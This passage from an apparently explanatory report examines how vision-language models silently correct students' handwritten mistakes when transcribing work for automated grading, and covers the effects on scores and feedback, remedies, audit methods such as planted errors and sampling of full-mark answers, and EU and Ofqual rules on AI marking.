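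It also needs good estimates of the error rates. If an auditor finds 4 repairs among 50 wrong answers, the 95% interval for r is about 3% to 19%. Even if f is known to be zero, the corrected proportion could be from 77% to 81%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that using the same error rates for two groups can reverse the comparison between them if their rates differ.

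Suppose class A truly gets 80% right and class B 78%, but the system repairs 8% of class A's errors and 20% of class B's. The reported scores are then 81.6% and 82.4%. If the school corrects both scores by assuming an 8% repair rate, it gets 80% and 80.9%, so class B still appears to be ahead.

### Validity frameworks for automated scoring

Researchers have proposed broader checks for automated scoring than agreement alone. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), which is about a French language test, describes how these frameworks gradually moved towards Kane's approach. The one it uses for high-stakes tests asks several questions:

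- Does the system assess the skill that the test is meant to measure?
- How do its scores relate to human scores, given that human scores have their own limitations?
- What kinds of response make automated scoring invalid?
- Do the automated scores relate to other parts of the test, and to outside measures of the same skill, as human scores do?
- How would the reported results change if automated scores replaced human ones?

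Comparing the scores with other measures is a useful check in general, but it could easily miss silent correction. If the system repairs the same share of everyone's errors, the correlations will hardly change.

The questions about invalid responses and changed results are more helpful here. An auditor could test wrong answers whose corrections are easy to predict, then work out how many learners would cross a pass mark.

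### What a teacher can no longer see

Some scores matter mainly because they help a teacher decide what to teach next. Silent correction can damage this diagnostic use more than it damages the score.

Suppose a pupil solves 2(x + 3) = 11 like this:

1. 2x + 3 = 11
2. 2x = 8
3. x = 4

The pupil forgot to multiply the 3 by 2. The rest of the working follows correctly from that mistake, so a teacher who gives one mark per step, with credit for correct steps after an error, would award 2 out of 3. If the system transcribes the first line as 2x + 6 = 11, the expansion looks correct, but 2x = 8 looks like a mistake in subtraction. The mark is still 2 out of 3, but the system tells the pupil to practise subtraction instead of expanding brackets.

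Comparing total marks would show perfect agreement here, but comparing the types of error, as in the circuit homework test, would catch such cases. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends calculating kappa for each category as well as overall, because the overall value can hide a problem in one category.

The loss is greatest when a teacher relies on a single question. If a question at the end of a lesson tests one misconception, and the system repairs 8% of wrong answers, the teacher will miss 8% of the pupils who revealed it. Asking several questions helps. Suppose a pupil makes the same error on four questions, and the teacher intervenes only after seeing it at least three times. If repairs happen independently, the teacher would miss only about 3% of such pupils at an 8% repair rate, but 38% at a 32% rate, the highest in DiploMat's test with photographed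 solutions. Extra questions of the same kind won't help if a model consistently repairs a particular error.

Irvine's system illustrates why diagnostic use needs its own check. The AI's scores there were only for reference, so a silent correction couldn't change a student's grade, but it could leave the student with no explanation of what they had done wrong.

### Who gains marks and who loses help

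If all errors are equally likely to be repaired, learners who make the most errors gain the most marks and lose the most feedback. In the example with 100 questions, the learner with 50 wrong answers has 4 errors hidden on average, while the learner with 5 wrong answers has 0.4. Weaker learners may also be at a disadvantage because VLMs described pupils' work less accurately when it contained errors.

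Whether the extra marks help a learner depends on how the school uses the score. If a school offers extra lessons to everyone who scores below 50, some learners with 46 to 49 right answers would no longer qualify. If 50 were instead the pass mark for a certificate, those learners would benefit, at least until they needed the knowledge they lacked. When places are limited, a learner whose answers were all correct could lose a place to someone whose errors the system had corrected.

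Repairing a slip arguably makes a score more valid sometimes. If a quiz is about infinite series, a mistake in adding 3 and 2 may have little to do with what the quiz is meant to measure. Messick acknowledges that people can disagree about what is relevant. Skill in communicating mathematics, for example, may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader test of mathematical ability.

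A teacher who doesn't want to penalise slips can say so in the rubric and forgive every learner's. If a system silently corrects 8% of slips, some learners lose marks for the same mistakes that are corrected for others. Silent correction also hides slips from a teacher who might have wanted to mention them without deducting marks.

### Is this different from a lenient teacher?

A human marker who overlooks 8% of errors raises scores by the same formula. Measurement researchers have long treated differences in markers' severity as a source of construct-irrelevant variance. *A Framework of Construct-Irrelevant Variance for Contextualized Constructed Response Assessment* proposes measuring this variance with many-facet Rasch measurement, a statistical model that separates the effects of markers' severity from those of the questions and their contexts.

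Leniency is easier to investigate when the marker works from the original page, because a second marker can find the error there and someone can ask the first marker why it received credit. If a system corrected the error during transcription, a second marker who sees only the transcription will find nothing to question. Statistical adjustment for leniency is also less useful, because it compares marks for the same work, and graders that share a faulty transcription may all appear equally strict.

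A lenient teacher affects the classes they mark, but one AI model may grade every class in a school, and the school may change the model between terms. If the repair rate falls from 8% to 2%, the learner with 50 right answers drops from 54 marks to 51 despite having learned just as much. Boyer simulated automated graders and found that grader bias, and changes in that bias, affected how comparable total scores were, particularly at the top and bottom of the scale. A school that tracks progress from year to year therefore needs to know whether its grader has changed.

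## Choosing a remedy before use

The easiest remedy for silent correction is to add a sentence to the transcription prompt telling the model to copy mistakes as written. Harder remedies hide the surrounding work from the model, retrain it, or redesign the whole system. All of these target assumption-driven correction, so they won't stop a tutor from giving in to a learner who pushes back.

### Telling the model to copy mistakes

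Yu and colleagues added the line "Do not correct any math or logical error or typos" to their prompt. Without it, GPT-4.1-mini had corrected the student's 3 + 2 = 6 in one run out of three. With it, the correction did not recur in repeated runs, but they don't say how many runs they did. If the instruction had no effect and the model still corrected the sum a third of the time, the chance of seeing no correction would be about 30% in three runs and about 4% in eight.

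With the instruction, fewer than 2% of the Irvine samples still contained unwanted corrections, one of which was the altered exponent in the series problem. Yu and colleagues don't report the rate without the instruction, so the 2% doesn't show how much the instruction helped.

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama made that comparison by repeating their held-out test with a one-sentence instruction to transcribe exactly what was written, even if the equation was wrong. Repairs fell in all ten open models, from 0.9–8.0% of readings of false equations to 0.0–6.2%. But six models still met the criterion of clearly making more than twice as many repairs as their ordinary misreadings would predict.

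The effect varied widely between models. Gemma-4-12B's repair rate fell from 6.8% to zero, while Qwen3.5-4B's fell only from 8.0% to 6.2%. Qwen3.8-27B's rate fell from 4.6% to 3.0%, but its ratio of observed to expected repairs (O/E) stayed at about 7. The sentence seems to have made that model misread less in general without weakening its bias towards the right answer. A school therefore can't assume an instruction that worked on one model will work on another.

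Telling a model not to correct errors can also make it misread correct text more often. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, the researchers warned two small models that a page might contain typos or scrambled words and told them not to fix any. This removed roughly 30 to 50% of the extra errors that altered words had caused. But Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate rose from 0.29% to 0.66% on unaltered pages, while it fell from about 2.3% to 1.7% on pages with shuffled words. At those rates, the instruction would add more errors than it removed if fewer than about 38% of the pages contained shuffled words. A teacher marking spelling might still want it, because a silently corrected misspelling matters more there than an ordinary misreading.

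A prompt should also cover handwriting that the model can't read. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) describes two prompts for exam answers. One asked for the exact words and told the model to skip anything unreadable, and the other asked for its best attempt. Skipping a word leaves no sign that it is missing, and asking for a best attempt invites guessing. Asking the model to write "illegible" in place of the word would avoid both problems, if the model follows the instruction.

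### Judging a remedy on right and wrong work

With the instruction, GLM-4.6V-Flash's repair rate fell from 0.9% to zero, but its rate of exact transcription for true equations also fell, from 85.7% to 73.3%. A school that checked only wrong answers would miss the second effect. In a batch of 1,000 answers with 200 wrong ones, the instruction would prevent about 2 repairs and cause the model to mistranscribe about 99 more correct answers. Not all of those students would lose marks, but the harm would still outweigh the benefit.

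Kawakatsu and Ishiyama therefore judge each remedy by two tests. First, the model must stop meeting the criterion, and its O/E must clearly fall by more than half. Second, its rate of exact transcription of true equations must fall by no more than 5 percentage points. The table shows how many models passed.

| Remedy | Models tested | Repairs clearly reduced | Accuracy kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
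| Instruction to copy mistakes | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Reading each symbol from its own image | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Asking about one position at a time | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on equations only | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on equations and general expressions | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Blocking attention to the numbers being combined | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Only two remedies got a model through both tests, and in both cases the model was Gemma-4-12B. A zero in the table doesn't prove that a remedy is useless, because repairs are rare and the intervals for O/E are wide.

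### Hiding the arithmetic

A model that sees only one symbol has no arithmetic to complete. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama cut each equation into separate images of its symbols and had the models read them one by one. O/E fell to about a sixth of its usual value on average, and it fell below the criterion for six of the ten models. But the share of true equations transcribed exactly also fell, by 24 to 85 percentage points, because the models lost the context that helps them read unclear symbols. Even a 24-point drop would mean that 192 more of the 800 correct answers in the batch were mistranscribed.

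Real pages would make this even harder, because a school's software would first have to find the symbols and could split them in the wrong places.

Asking the model for one symbol at a time, in order, avoids the cutting because the model sees the whole equation. This failed almost completely. The models lost track of their place, and none got more than 3.6% of the true equations exactly right.

Separate readings may be more useful as a check on the normal transcription than as a replacement for it. About half of the held-out repairs changed a digit that the same model had read correctly every time without the arithmetic. Software could compare the two readings and flag any digit where they differ. Nobody seems to have tested how many false alarms this would cause on students' work.

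### Retraining the model

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also fine-tuned three models, training them further on 3,000 true and false handwritten equations, each with a faithful transcription as the target. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Repairs fell by 3.4 to 6.6 percentage points, and the models also read true equations better. But their accuracy on 1,196 general handwritten expressions fell by 14.5 to 23.8 points, which a school would have missed if it had tested only equations.

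Adding 3,000 general expressions to the training material solved that problem:

| Model | Repairs before | Repairs after | General expressions before | General expressions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 0.7% | 67.6% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4.6% | 1.6% | 62.9% | 70.2% |

None of the three models still met the criterion, and all of them read true equations more accurately than before. They failed the first test only because the reduction in O/E was too uncertain. This is the most promising result of the comparison because every measured kind of transcription improved.

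The false equations used for fine-tuning had errors only in the result. When the error was in one of the numbers being combined, the improvement carried over in only one of the three models. A model that a school fine-tunes on wrong final answers may therefore still silently correct mistakes in the working. The training material needs to include the kinds of mistakes students make, in the places where they make them.

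Fine-tuning also requires a model that the school or supplier can train and thousands of verified examples, and they must repeat the work whenever the model changes. This is more realistic for an exam board than for a single teacher.

Blocking the model's attention to the numbers being combined is even less practical because it requires access to the model's internal computations, which commercial services don't normally offer. It did little harm to true equations in six of the seven models tested, but four models still met the criterion.

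### Choosing a specialised or a general model

Specialised recognisers for handwritten mathematics may not suit whole quiz pages. The four in DiploMat made almost no repairs, but they were reading single expressions of the kind they had trained on. A quiz page has several lines, words between the formulas and crossed-out attempts. On difficult pages from Irvine, Mathpix was more literal than GPT-4.1-mini but produced far fewer usable transcriptions.

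The traditional programs Tesseract and docTR were a good choice for typed English text. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, neither restored any of the shuffled words it misread, and their word error rates on unaltered pages were only 0.31% and 0.55%. In Korean, however, Tesseract's error rate was 40%. A larger VLM isn't a dependable alternative either, since among five sizes of Qwen3.5, the second-smallest lost the least accuracy when words were altered.

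No one has published a direct comparison of these systems on real students' mistakes that counts both the errors each system hides and the correct answers it garbles. Until someone does, a school has to run the comparison on its own students' work.

### Withholding the problem and the solution

A model that transcribes students' work has no obvious need for the reference solution or the rubric, and either could suggest what the student should have written. In *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026), the researchers withheld the official solution, the rubric and the score from the model that transcribed a thermodynamics exam. They also told it not to solve the problem, correct the student or compare the work with an ideal solution. Their aim was to group similar answers, and they did not test whether these precautions reduced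 corrections.

The problem statement is a harder choice. Yu and colleagues included it deliberately, because it helps GPT-4.1-mini make sense of messy writing.

No published test seems to compare transcriptions of the same pages made with and without the problem. The indirect evidence is mixed. Blocking attention to the numbers in a sum reduced repairs, which suggests that less context would help. But GPT-4.1-mini garbled "divergent" in the answer box, where it had little context. A school can test this on its own system by transcribing the same scripts with and without the problem, then counting the repaired errors and the correct answers that were misread.

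### Grading from the transcription or from the page

Some systems grade directly from the image instead of transcribing it first. The grader can then check the page when something is unclear, and no error can be lost in transcription. But the same model now sees the student's work and the expected answer together.

Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, tested this design on about 600 submissions from two courses at the University of Illinois. In a single request, they gave the model the photograph, the problem, the rubric and, optionally, a reference solution, and asked it to both transcribe and grade the work. They combined the two steps because some of them had earlier found this more accurate than doing each separately. Instructors also graded every submission, so the researchers could compare the model's and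 the instructors' decisions on each rubric item.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the instructors on 95% of rubric items. Most of its errors (87%) came from misreading the work rather than misapplying the rubric, so grading from the image did not remove the transcription problem. It wrongly selected 2.5 items for every item it wrongly left out.

Some of these errors were close to silent correction. The models occasionally reported text that wasn't on the page, and this text sometimes resembled the reference solution and raised the score. In one case the model noted that a photograph was rotated but still reported a correct final answer that the student had not written. The models invented text mostly when images were blurred or rotated, so better photographs should help. Levine and colleagues did not run the grader without the reference solution to test whether the invented text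 came from it.

Other evidence doesn't settle the question. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* tested the extraction of product codes from 150 business documents. Systems that transcribed the document in a separate step had a median score of 93.5%, against 68.6% for one-step systems. But the two-step systems used the large model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the second step, while the one-step systems used only small models. The product codes were also random, so a model had no expected value to restore.

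The strongest reason to separate transcription from grading is that a school can then give each model different information. The grader benefits from a reference solution. *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o's marks came closer to human ones when the prompt included official solutions and a rubric. If the same model reads and grades the page in one step, it must see the solution while reading. A separate transcriber can work without it, and the school keeps a transcript that it can compare with the page.

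A school that prefers to grade in one step can still limit what the model does. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the model receives an image of a single answer and judges each criterion separately, and ordinary software adds up the marks. This prevents errors in addition and keeps one student's work from affecting another's marks. But the model is also instructed to forgive minor transcription slips in intermediate steps, which could include a student's own copying mistakes.

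### Typed and structured answers

If students type their answers, no model has to read their handwriting. The models in DiploMat almost never repaired a false equation when copying typed text, and 89 to 100% of their copies were exact.

A model can silently correct a student's answer even when it is typed. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also gave the models a typed equation and asked what number the student had written as the answer. Eight of the ten models gave the correct result instead of the written one in no more than 6% of their responses, but Qwen3.8-27B did so in 19% and Molmo2-O-7B in 30%. A system should therefore take a typed answer directly from the form and compare it with the key using ordinary software, which won't replace a wrong answer with the correct one.

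However, typing suits only some questions. Levine and colleagues point out that most platforms need a single correct answer or a fixed grading rule, which makes proofs almost impossible to mark this way. Students may also be slow to type long derivations, in which case the test partly measures typing skill.

One compromise is to keep handwriting but give the page more structure. The printed words in Irvine's answer boxes stopped GPT-4.1-mini from filling blank boxes with invented solutions. Neater writing alone is not enough, because models still did worse on incorrect work than on correct work in the clean copies that Lucy and colleagues made.

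### A choice for a weekly quiz

Suppose a course has ten weekly quizzes of three handwritten questions each, which together count for 10% of the grade. Each question is worth a third of a percentage point, so silently correcting one answer hardly changes a student's grade. The main harm is that the student gets no feedback on the mistake and the teacher doesn't see it.

The school decides on two steps. It gives the transcriber the problem but not the reference solution, and it prints words in the answer boxes. It then has to choose a model and a prompt. The table applies DiploMat's rates to 200 wrong and 800 correct answers:

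| Model | Instruction to copy mistakes | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers not copied exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | no | 14 | 64 |
| Gemma-4-12B | yes | 0 | 72 |
| Gemma-4-31B | no | 7 | 23 |
| Gemma-4-31B | yes | 3 | 30 |

The instruction is worth using with either model. With it, the larger model hides about 3 more mistakes than the smaller one but copies 42 more correct answers exactly. The larger model is probably the better choice for a quiz, because frequent misreadings would make students lose marks and confidence in the system.

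These rates come from clean, single equations, and the models silently corrected far more answers in photographed solutions. The school should replace these rates with counts from its own students' scripts before choosing a remedy. Fine-tuning would be hard to justify when so little is at stake.

### A choice for a certificate examination

Suppose an examination has 40 one-mark questions and a pass mark of 24. A candidate with 23 right answers has 17 wrong ones, and one repair would turn a fail into a pass. If the system repairs 1.6% of wrong answers, as Gemma-4-31B did with the instruction, the chance of at least one repair is 1 − 0.984¹⁷, or about 24%. At 7%, the lowest rate for the photographed solutions, the chance is about 71%. These figures assume that repairs are independent and that the grader makes no other mistakes.

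None of the remedies makes that risk small enough. Even if an exam board found no repairs in 600 wrong answers, the true rate could still be about 0.5%, which would give this candidate an 8% chance of passing by mistake. Levine and colleagues consider their best model accurate enough for practice problems but not for high-stakes use. Yu and colleagues say midterms and finals would need much more conservative human checks than their quizzes did.

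The board should therefore ask for typed answers wherever a number or a short expression is enough, and have ordinary software mark them. Where students can earn marks for their working, people should mark it from the original pages. An AI grader can still point out steps that a marker may have missed, but its transcription shouldn't be used to determine who passes.

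## Checking marks in use and handling appeals

Some silent corrections will get through however carefully a school chooses its system, so somebody has to keep checking the marks while it is in use. Reviewers usually start with answers that lost marks or led to complaints. This can miss silently corrected answers, which tend to get full marks and give the learner no reason to complain.

### Where reviewers usually look

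Suppose a class submits 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and the system silently corrects and accepts 16 of the wrong ones (8%). If it makes no other mistakes, it gives full marks to 816 answers and deducts marks from 184. A teacher who checks only those 184 against the original pages will find none of the 16, because they are among the answers given full marks.

Yu and colleagues plan to have people review answers that are clearly correct but didn't get full credit, which would help only students who lost marks. One of their existing checks can catch an undeserved mark. When they grade with o3-mini, they run it three times, report the score closest to the average, and send the answer to a person if exactly one run gave full credit. If an answer that deserves 2 out of 3 scores 3, 2 and 2, a person reviews it, but if it scores 3, 3 and 2, nobody does and the student gets 3. The check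 therefore works when the model usually detects the error, but not when it usually misses it or when the error disappeared during transcription.

Other systems refer an answer to a person when the model's confidence is low. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project that did this and whose marks agreed with benchmark marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of responses. But if the model that reads the handwriting has already repaired an error, the grading model receives a correct equation and its confidence is likely to be high, so such referrals will probably miss most repairs. The handwriting model's confidence might be more useful, if the system records it.

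### Regrading the circuit homework

In their work on circuit homework, Sun and colleagues tested a more thorough kind of review on the 821 solutions without verified transcriptions. It works like this:

1. Experts study the transcription errors in the other 513 solutions and write criteria for spotting similar ones.
2. GPT-5.1 grades the 821 new transcriptions.
3. For every solution that lost points, GPT-5.1 uses the criteria to look for likely transcription errors, and rates its confidence in each as high or low.
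4. A teaching assistant grades the solutions with low-confidence errors by hand.
5. GPT-5.1 regrades the rest, with instructions to ignore anything it has identified as a transcription error.

| Model that read the handwriting | Point agreement before | Point agreement after | Solutions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.91% | 74.42% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.87% | 75.76% | 4.4% |

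This is a good result for so little human work. A grader that gave everyone full marks would have agreed with the experts about 72% of the time. The system agreed with them less often than that before regrading and slightly more often afterwards.

The teaching assistant may have produced much of the improvement. With Gemini as the reader, about 37 more solutions matched the experts' deductions, and the assistant had graded about 27. With GPT-5.1 as the reader, 73 more matched and the assistant had graded about 36, so at least half of that gain came from the automatic regrading. A simple second round of grading, without the search for transcription errors, might also have helped, but Sun and colleagues didn't test that.

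They rechecked only solutions that had lost points because transcription errors mostly led to undeserved deductions, and because checking fewer solutions costs less. This is a sensible way to protect students from unfair deductions, but it misses two kinds of false acceptance. A solution got full marks and was never rechecked if the reader corrected the student's only mistake, or if the reader copied that mistake faithfully and the grader overlooked it.

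A solution may contain two mistakes, one that sends it into the procedure and another that the reader has repaired. To catch the repaired mistake, GPT-5.1 would have to flag a line that looks correct. The procedure can even create false acceptances. If a student really wrote 4/234 instead of 4/243, and GPT-5.1 confidently attributes the error to the transcription, its instructions require it to ignore the student's mistake. Sending the uncertain cases to a person reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

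### Planting errors in live batches

To find silent corrections, a school has to check answers that nobody is worried about. The cheapest way to start is to put scripts with known errors among the real ones:

1. Choose wrong answers that learners gave in earlier terms, and have several people copy them by hand onto the normal answer sheets.
2. For each one, record the wrong symbol, the correct symbol and the mark it deserves.
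3. Scan these scripts with the real ones, under invented names.
4. After grading, compare the transcriptions and marks with the record. Then remove the planted scripts before calculating any class results.

If the system repairs a share r of wrong answers, it will miss the chance to repair any of n planted answers with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one repair, that probability must be no more than 5%, which gives:

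n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

| Repair rate | Planted answers needed | Where a rate like this occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 8 | The highest rate on FERMAT's photographed solutions |
| 8% | 36 | The highest rate on DiploMat's clean equations |
| 2% | 149 | Qwen3.5-9B after retraining |
| 0.9% | 332 | The lowest rate among the open models on clean equations |

These numbers are large enough to detect a repair but too small to measure the rate. At a rate of 8%, the school should expect about three repairs in 36 planted answers. If it finds none, the true rate could still be almost 8%.

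The formula also assumes that the planted answers are independent tests. Thirty-six copies of the same slip would mainly show how the system handles that slip, and grading one page 36 times would be even less informative. The school should vary the questions, the handwriting and the kinds of mistake.

A course with ten weekly quizzes could plant four wrong answers in each, 40 in total. But if the supplier changes the model halfway through, only 20 of them test the new model, and the chance of catching an 8% repair rate falls to about 81%. It would be better to plant a full set of 40 as soon as the model or prompt changes.

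### Sampling answers with full marks

Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find the others, a person has to check real answers that got full marks. In the example, 16 of the 816 accepted answers (about 2%) are false. By the same formula, the school needs a random sample of about 152 accepted answers for a 95% chance of including at least one false one. The exact figure is about 139, because nobody checks the same answer twice.

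This takes about four times as many answers as planting errors does, because most answers with full marks deserve them. Checking 152 answers at two minutes each would take about five hours. That may be reasonable for a large course, since a three-question quiz produces 1,080 answers in a class of 360 students, roughly the size of one of the Irvine courses. A teacher with one class of 30 would have to pool several weeks of students' work.

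The checker should mark the original page before seeing the transcription or the AI's mark. Even then, the checker can miss false acceptances. If they notice only four out of five, the sample has to grow to about 190.

Sampling accepted answers from learners who lost many marks elsewhere is much more efficient. With a repair rate of 8%, a learner who gets half the questions right will have about 4 false acceptances among 54 accepted answers per 100 questions. Checking 39 accepted answers from such learners gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false acceptance. For learners who get 95% of questions right, it would take 713.

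But this makes weaker learners more likely to lose an undeserved mark, even though stronger learners may have received some too. A school can avoid that by using the targeted sample only to find out whether the system has a problem, and a random sample to estimate how common the problem is. It shouldn't take marks away only from the learners whose work it happened to check.

When a check finds one false acceptance, there are usually others. A sample of 152 would contain about three of the 16 on average, leaving about 13 among the unchecked answers. The school should therefore check every answer to the affected question, especially where other learners might have made the same mistake. In a weekly quiz, it may be enough to correct the feedback and leave the marks alone. An examination that decides who passes needs a rule, written beforehand, for correcting everyone's marks.

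### Comparing two readers

A second model can transcribe every page, which is usually impractical for people. Software compares the two transcriptions and sends any difference that could affect the mark to a person, who looks at the image. If one model transcribes the student's answer as 533 and the other as 333, the person can see that it says 533.

Comparing two readers works better when they make different mistakes. Suppose each reader repairs 8% of wrong answers, or 16 out of 200. If their repairs are independent, the second reader will repair only about one of the first reader's 16, and the comparison will reveal the other 15. If the second reader repairs half of those 16, the comparison will miss 8.

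Two similar models are likely to make the same repairs. Models from the same developer may have learned from much of the same material, and a newer version may keep an older one's habits. Using a model from another developer helps less than one might hope, because repairs all tend towards the same answer. If two models misread a smudged 5 by chance, one may write 3 and the other 6, and the difference reveals the error. But if the arithmetic in 37 × 9 = 533 influences both models, both will write 333. In DiploMat's held-out test, nine of the ten open models had this bias, although they came from several developers.

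The second reader should therefore work differently from the first. It could be a specialised recogniser, or a model that receives only the answer box, without the problem or the working. Asking the first model to check its own transcription is a poor substitute, because models in DiploMat tended to repeat a repair when they later reported the digit.

A very different reader will also cause more false alarms. GPT-4.1-mini transcribed 84% of the difficult Irvine solutions acceptably, and Mathpix 55%. At those rates, a school that paired them would get one acceptable and one unacceptable transcription for at least 29% of such pages. Most of those differences would have nothing to do with silent correction. The school could have fewer differences to check if it compared only final answers, but it would then miss silent corrections in the working.

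A person should settle each difference. A vote among three or more models would make matters worse if most of them had the same bias, because they would outvote a model that had read the learner's work as written.

### Showing learners the transcription

Learners know best what they meant to write, so a school can show each learner the transcription next to the image of the page and ask whether the two match. This takes little effort and should work well for finding misreadings that lose learners marks.

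Showing learners the transcription will probably reveal fewer silent corrections. A learner who made a careless slip may read the corrected line and remember writing it that way. One who does notice the correction could lose marks by reporting it. The school can weaken the incentive to stay quiet by asking for the check before it releases the marks, and by asking only which symbols differ, not whether the mark is fair. But a learner who knows the right answer by then can still guess whether reporting a difference would raise or lower the mark. The transcription is still worth showing, because a learner who discovers the change later can see what went wrong.

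Teachers can use the same display. No More Marking lets schools see every transcription on a task's feedback page and recommends checking the transcription when a result looks unusual. If a school is unhappy with the AI's judgements, it can delete them and add more human ones. Checking unusual results is a good way to find sentences that the AI invented from a young child's illegible marks, but it would probably miss a transcription that corrected two of a pupil's spelling mistakes, because the result would look ordinary.

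### Who appeals, and against which marks

Appeals, like complaints, are unlikely to reveal marks that are too high. A learner who thinks a mark is too low can ask for a review, but a learner with an undeserved mark has little reason to and may take the mark as proof that the answer was right. Other candidates may lose out, for example by missing one of a limited number of places, but they can't see the successful candidate's script, so they don't know there is anything to challenge.

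A school should therefore let teachers and markers ask for a review too, and accept requests to review marks that seem too high. A teacher may notice that a pupil who can't expand brackets in class got full marks for doing so in the quiz. An exam board can also open a review itself when a planted error or a sample reveals a problem.

The reviewer needs the original page, not just the transcription. To find where an error disappeared, the reviewer also needs the transcription the grader used, the prompt, the model version and the original mark. Rerunning the system can't replace these records, because the same page can produce a different transcription each time.

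It is harder to decide how much of the script to review. Suppose a student appeals against a deduction on question 2, and the system silently corrected a mistake on question 1. If the reviewer re-marks everything and can lower the total, students with a good case may be afraid to appeal. If the review covers only question 2, the undeserved mark on question 1 stays. Limiting appeals to the disputed question seems fairer, provided the school also checks a random sample of answers that got full marks, regardless of who appealed.

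AI marking could make appeals harder to run even when the learner has lost marks. Sir Ian Bauckham, head of Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, told MPs that students in important exams should be able to ask why they received a particular mark. According to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), he also warned that appeals, which now let students have another person review the decision, would become "complex and difficult" to run if AI did the main marking.

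### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, but the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to an update that month to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

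The rules will cover a grading system already on the market or in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what the school does with its output. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify systems as high-risk if they determine final grades, or intermediate grades that count towards them. The draft also includes systems that only propose these grades, so a school can't avoid the rules by having a teacher approve each mark.

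Tutors that only give feedback and guidance are generally not high-risk. But the draft counts a learning assistant as high-risk if a teacher uses its reports when deciding on grades. The rules could therefore apply to the same tutor in one school but not in another.

The draft is less clear about transcription tools. It exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human decision, such as text processing for university applications. A supplier would have a weak case for exempting exam transcription on the same grounds if graders see only the transcription, because a changed digit can change the mark. The draft's grading examples don't address this case.

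The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* gives the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. For a school or exam board, the most relevant ones are:

- It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- It must monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and stop using it.
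- It must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as it controls them, for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.
- It must tell learners that it is using the system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

None of this specifically requires anyone to check answers that received full marks. A school could assign a trained teacher who reviews only deductions, and still miss every silent correction. The article also doesn't say that the logs must include the page image or its transcription. Six months may also be too short if a learner questions an autumn mark at the end of the school year. A school that wants to be able to investigate should keep the page and the transcription together until the last date for appeals, within the limits of data protection law.

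### Human marking in England

England has a stricter rule for regulated qualifications. In September 2023, Ofqual told awarding organisations that using AI as the sole marker of students' work doesn't comply with its regulations, partly because marking decisions require human judgement (Ofqual, 2024). It was also concerned that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marks unfair. It did see opportunities for AI to complement human marking and check its quality.

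Ofqual updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces a notice in which Ofqual said its regulatory approach was unchanged.

The ban also prevents an awarding organisation from replacing the human reviewer in an appeal with a second AI, because Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of ..." (quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*). Gateway applies the rule to all its qualifications, including those that a school or college marks itself. The rule doesn't apply to class quizzes that don't count towards a regulated qualification.

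A human marker prevents silent correction only if they read the learner's page. If an awarding organisation gives its markers typed transcriptions to spare them difficult handwriting, they make every judgement but may never see a mistake if the transcription has corrected it. Using AI to check human marking is safer in this respect when the person has marked from the page. If the marker deducted a point for 3 + 2 = 6 and the AI would have given full marks, the reviewer should look at the page again rather than assume the marker was too harsh.
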